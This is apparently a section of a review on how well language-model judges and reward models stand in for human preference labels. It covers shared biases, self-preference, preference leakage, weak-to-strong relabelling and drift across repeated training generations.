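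The rate of disagreement on everyday data is probably lower than 39.4%, because these pairs isolate single features, whereas ordinary responses also differ in substance. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced disagreement to 32.5% by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled worse. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, which suggests that a standard benchmark can miss this kind of error.

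### Close calls and divided opinions

Model judges also agree less with people on close calls. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of 750 responses and human comparisons of 500 pairs, with 25 people judging each response or pair. The responses answered open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. The researchers correlated the human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four prompted judges. The correlations were clearly lower among responses of similar quality and among those on which people disagreed.

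Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge. If a judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread, its correlation with quality is 0.71. Among responses whose quality varies only half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the judge's errors are no larger. The average human rating is also a less certain standard when people disagree.

The drop still matters, because close calls are common among the pairs that need new labels. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to the same request from one model, the average similarity between them (based on numerical representations of the texts) exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A developer who samples two responses from the current policy will often get two very similar ones, and the judge's preference may depend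 on a difference that people don't care about.

### Adding more judges

Developers often combine several models' labels in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as correct.

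The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but with independent mistakes the expected number is less than one.

The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is approximately

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

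where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. Here it was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/0.39\approx2.6$. The result was much the same for preference pairs from RewardBench, where the nine were worth 2.0 votes.

Keeping only unanimous labels does not remove every error either. The nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, so about one in eleven of the remaining labels would still be wrong. These errors would be on items where the models share a bias.

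A majority vote also hides how divided people are. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three language-inference datasets as Kohli to test whether a panel of 32 models could reproduce the shares of people who chose each label. Measured by squared distance from the human shares, the panel came as close as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset. By their extrapolation, adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 4.0.

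Both studies used mainly sentence-classification tasks, so their results might not apply to preferences between chat responses. But both found that different models make some of the same mistakes, and collecting more labels doesn't remove those.

### Judges that favour themselves or their relatives

A judge may also prefer its own answers. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answers simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with separate judgments of their quality. *UDA* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores, and finds differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

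In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and two other models scored the answers. Each of the twenty then chose between its own answer and another with nearly the same score, seeing the pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it consistently picked a designated answer when neither was its own.

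Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with 43% for the baseline. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%. Models also decided which answers were equally good, so some of the apparent bias could be a difference in taste between judges. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of these decisions in a sample chosen to be difficult.

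A judge model's bias toward its own writing matters most when it compares one of its own responses with another model's. If the policy generates both responses and also judges them, a general bias toward its own writing doesn't favour either, but a bias toward particular features of that writing still could.

Judges may also favour models trained on their output. In *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged comparisons between the students.

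The researchers had two teacher models judge each student, then measured how far the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeded the average of the two, as a percentage of that average. If its own teacher gives the student 60% and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The excess averaged 23.6% for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini but was about zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the models involved.

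When the teachers supplied only preference labels for existing responses and the students learned from them through DPO, the excess was 5.2%. This setup is the closest to replacing human labels. Some excess is to be expected, since a model trained on a judge's preferences should score higher with that judge. It becomes a problem when a developer uses the same judge to decide whether the new labels worked as well as human ones.

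A smaller test compared GPT-4's judgments directly with human labels on pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-family output. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response more often than it wrongly rejected it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Telling a judge not to favor related models may do little, since the judges in the main experiment could hardly recognize their students' writing when asked. In the smaller test, a prompt intended to reduce the bias left the difference at 18.3 points.

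### From a weaker model's labels to a stronger model

The studies so far examine judges. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested what a reward model learns from a judge's labels and whether it still agrees with people on other data. The researchers split each dataset in half and trained a small teacher model on the original labels in the first half. The teacher then relabelled the second half with probabilities rather than just winners, and a larger student model learned from those probabilities.

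The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, both trained on HelpSteer3. Accuracy means agreement with each dataset's own labels, which came from people for the first two datasets and from GPT-4 for UltraFeedback.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
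| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student agreed with people slightly more often than its teacher did, so it had not copied all of the teacher's mistakes. Some of those mistakes probably behaved like random errors and averaged out. But the student was only a little better than guessing on Anthropic's comparisons, a weakness that a developer would have missed by testing it only on HelpSteer3.

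The teacher's labels are not the main reason for this. A large model trained directly on Anthropic's labels scored 72.6% on them, which is 18.2 points more than the student. Le and colleagues divide such gaps into two parts:

$$18.2=\underbrace{(72.6-61.0)}_{\text{different dataset}}+\underbrace{(61.0-54.4)}_{\text{teacher's labels}}$$

The first part, 11.6 points, remains even when every label is original. Across 24 combinations of models and datasets, including some about harmlessness, the average gap was 6.37 points, of which 5.22 came from the change of dataset and 1.15 from the teacher's labels. On familiar data, the teacher's labels lowered performance by 1.01 points. On average, then, replacing the original labels caused about the same small drop on familiar and unfamiliar data, although the drop was larger in the example above.

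Le and colleagues reduced the damage on unfamiliar data to 0.23 points by penalizing the student when its internal representations moved too far from those of the original language model. The penalty did not help everywhere. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the student scored 56.8% on Anthropic's comparisons, below its teacher's 59.4%.

The experiment resembles the reuse of old human data, because the student learns human judgments from a model trained on them. But the teacher relabelled old responses from the dataset it was trained on. In practice, it would have to label a newer policy's responses, where it would probably make more mistakes.

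### The case for model labels

Model labels can nevertheless agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Yang and colleagues quote figures from MT-Bench, an early test of model judges, in which GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% to 82% of the time. But equal rates don't mean that the mistakes are equally harmful. Kohli calculated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for models, so people's departures from the majority were less alike than the models'.

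Models are also cheap and can apply one set of instructions to every pair. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 on scoring 2,000 answers this way and estimate that three human ratings per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. For preferences that people state clearly and models can recognize, the money saved could pay for much wider coverage.

In some experiments, model labels have worked as well as human ones. When Le and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness data, the Llama student scored 72.6% on held-out human comparisons with either its teacher's labels or the human ones. The Qwen student scored 71.5% with its teacher's labels and 71.3% with the human ones. The teacher had learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons of the same kind, so the result shows that a model can pass on human judgments accurately but doesn't show that it could do so without human data.

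In a less direct comparison from the same results, large models trained on GPT-4's labels for UltraFeedback predicted the human labels in HelpSteer3 better than models trained on Anthropic's human data did. They also predicted the human labels in Anthropic's data better than models trained on HelpSteer3 did. The margins were 3.5 to 4.6 points. Evidently, a label isn't guaranteed to be useful on other datasets just because a human made it. But differences in the responses may explain this result better than who labelled them. Preferred responses averaged 56 tokens in Anthropic's data, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3, so UltraFeedback was closer in length to each human dataset than the two were to each other.

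### What human judgment added in Skywork

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtering by people improved the reward model much more than filtering by language models alone. To test which part of the human work produced the improvement, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks.

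| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and detailed rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first gain could be due to chance, since the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before annotation. Quick human judgments were therefore not clearly better than the language models' labels, which had added 0.1 points. The large improvement came when people had the means to check answers. This fits the evidence that annotators without enough time or tools approve convincing but wrong answers.

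The contrast between human and model labels is also less clear because language models wrote the first version of the descriptions and helped with the checking. The researchers ran these tests only in the first of eight rounds, and they suggest that weaknesses in their model judges may have contributed to the poor result without human guidance.

More labels did not make up for poor ones. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional pairs with their existing labels did not improve the starting model, while training on checked pairs kept improving it. The team also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and used them for training, which raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. The original labels on those pairs must have been wrong more often than right by the benchmarks' standards, as one would expect if the errors were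 systematic.

The finished pipeline preserved much of the human preference. On the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without the reversed pairs agreed with people 77.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o as a prompted judge. The 67.7% figure also illustrates that the agreement above 80% on MT-Bench depends on which pairs people and models have to judge.

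### Repeating the process over generations

A developer may use one model's labels to train a second, then use the second to label data for a third. If each generation agrees with the one before on a share $a$ of pairs and makes new random mistakes, its agreement with the original human labels after $g$ generations is

$$\frac12+\frac12(2a-1)^g$$

With $a=0.9$, the formula gives 82% after two generations and 70% after four. It is too pessimistic if training averages out some of the mistakes, as it seems to have done for the Llama student. It is also unreliable for systematic mistakes, which successive generations may share or exaggerate.

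Few experiments seem to have repeated this process and measured how far the labels moved from the original human ones. Related work mostly studies generated content. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) trained each of four model generations on the previous one's answers and compared them with models trained on the original human data. Quality did not decline uniformly across its measures. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), repeated training on selected images shifted an image model toward warm colours, and in some settings a growing share of its images became blurry and almost uniform. Neither experiment measured changes in preference labels.

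Theory gives a clearer picture of one extreme case. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for a response is its own log-probability for it, so no human label enters after the start. Putting this reward into the known solution of the RLHF objective, with the current model as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model writes one response 60% of the time and another 40%. With $\beta=1$, the first response's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. This helps if people prefer the first response, but if they prefer the second, it nearly eliminates the response they prefer. Any human influence comes from the starting model, and further rounds can't correct its errors.

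People's preferences may change as well. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a platform that retrains on outputs its users select, while the users' preferences drift toward what the model shows them. Agreement between the model and its current users could then rise even as both move away from the original judgments. Detecting this would require comparing each generation of the model with labels people gave before the retraining began.
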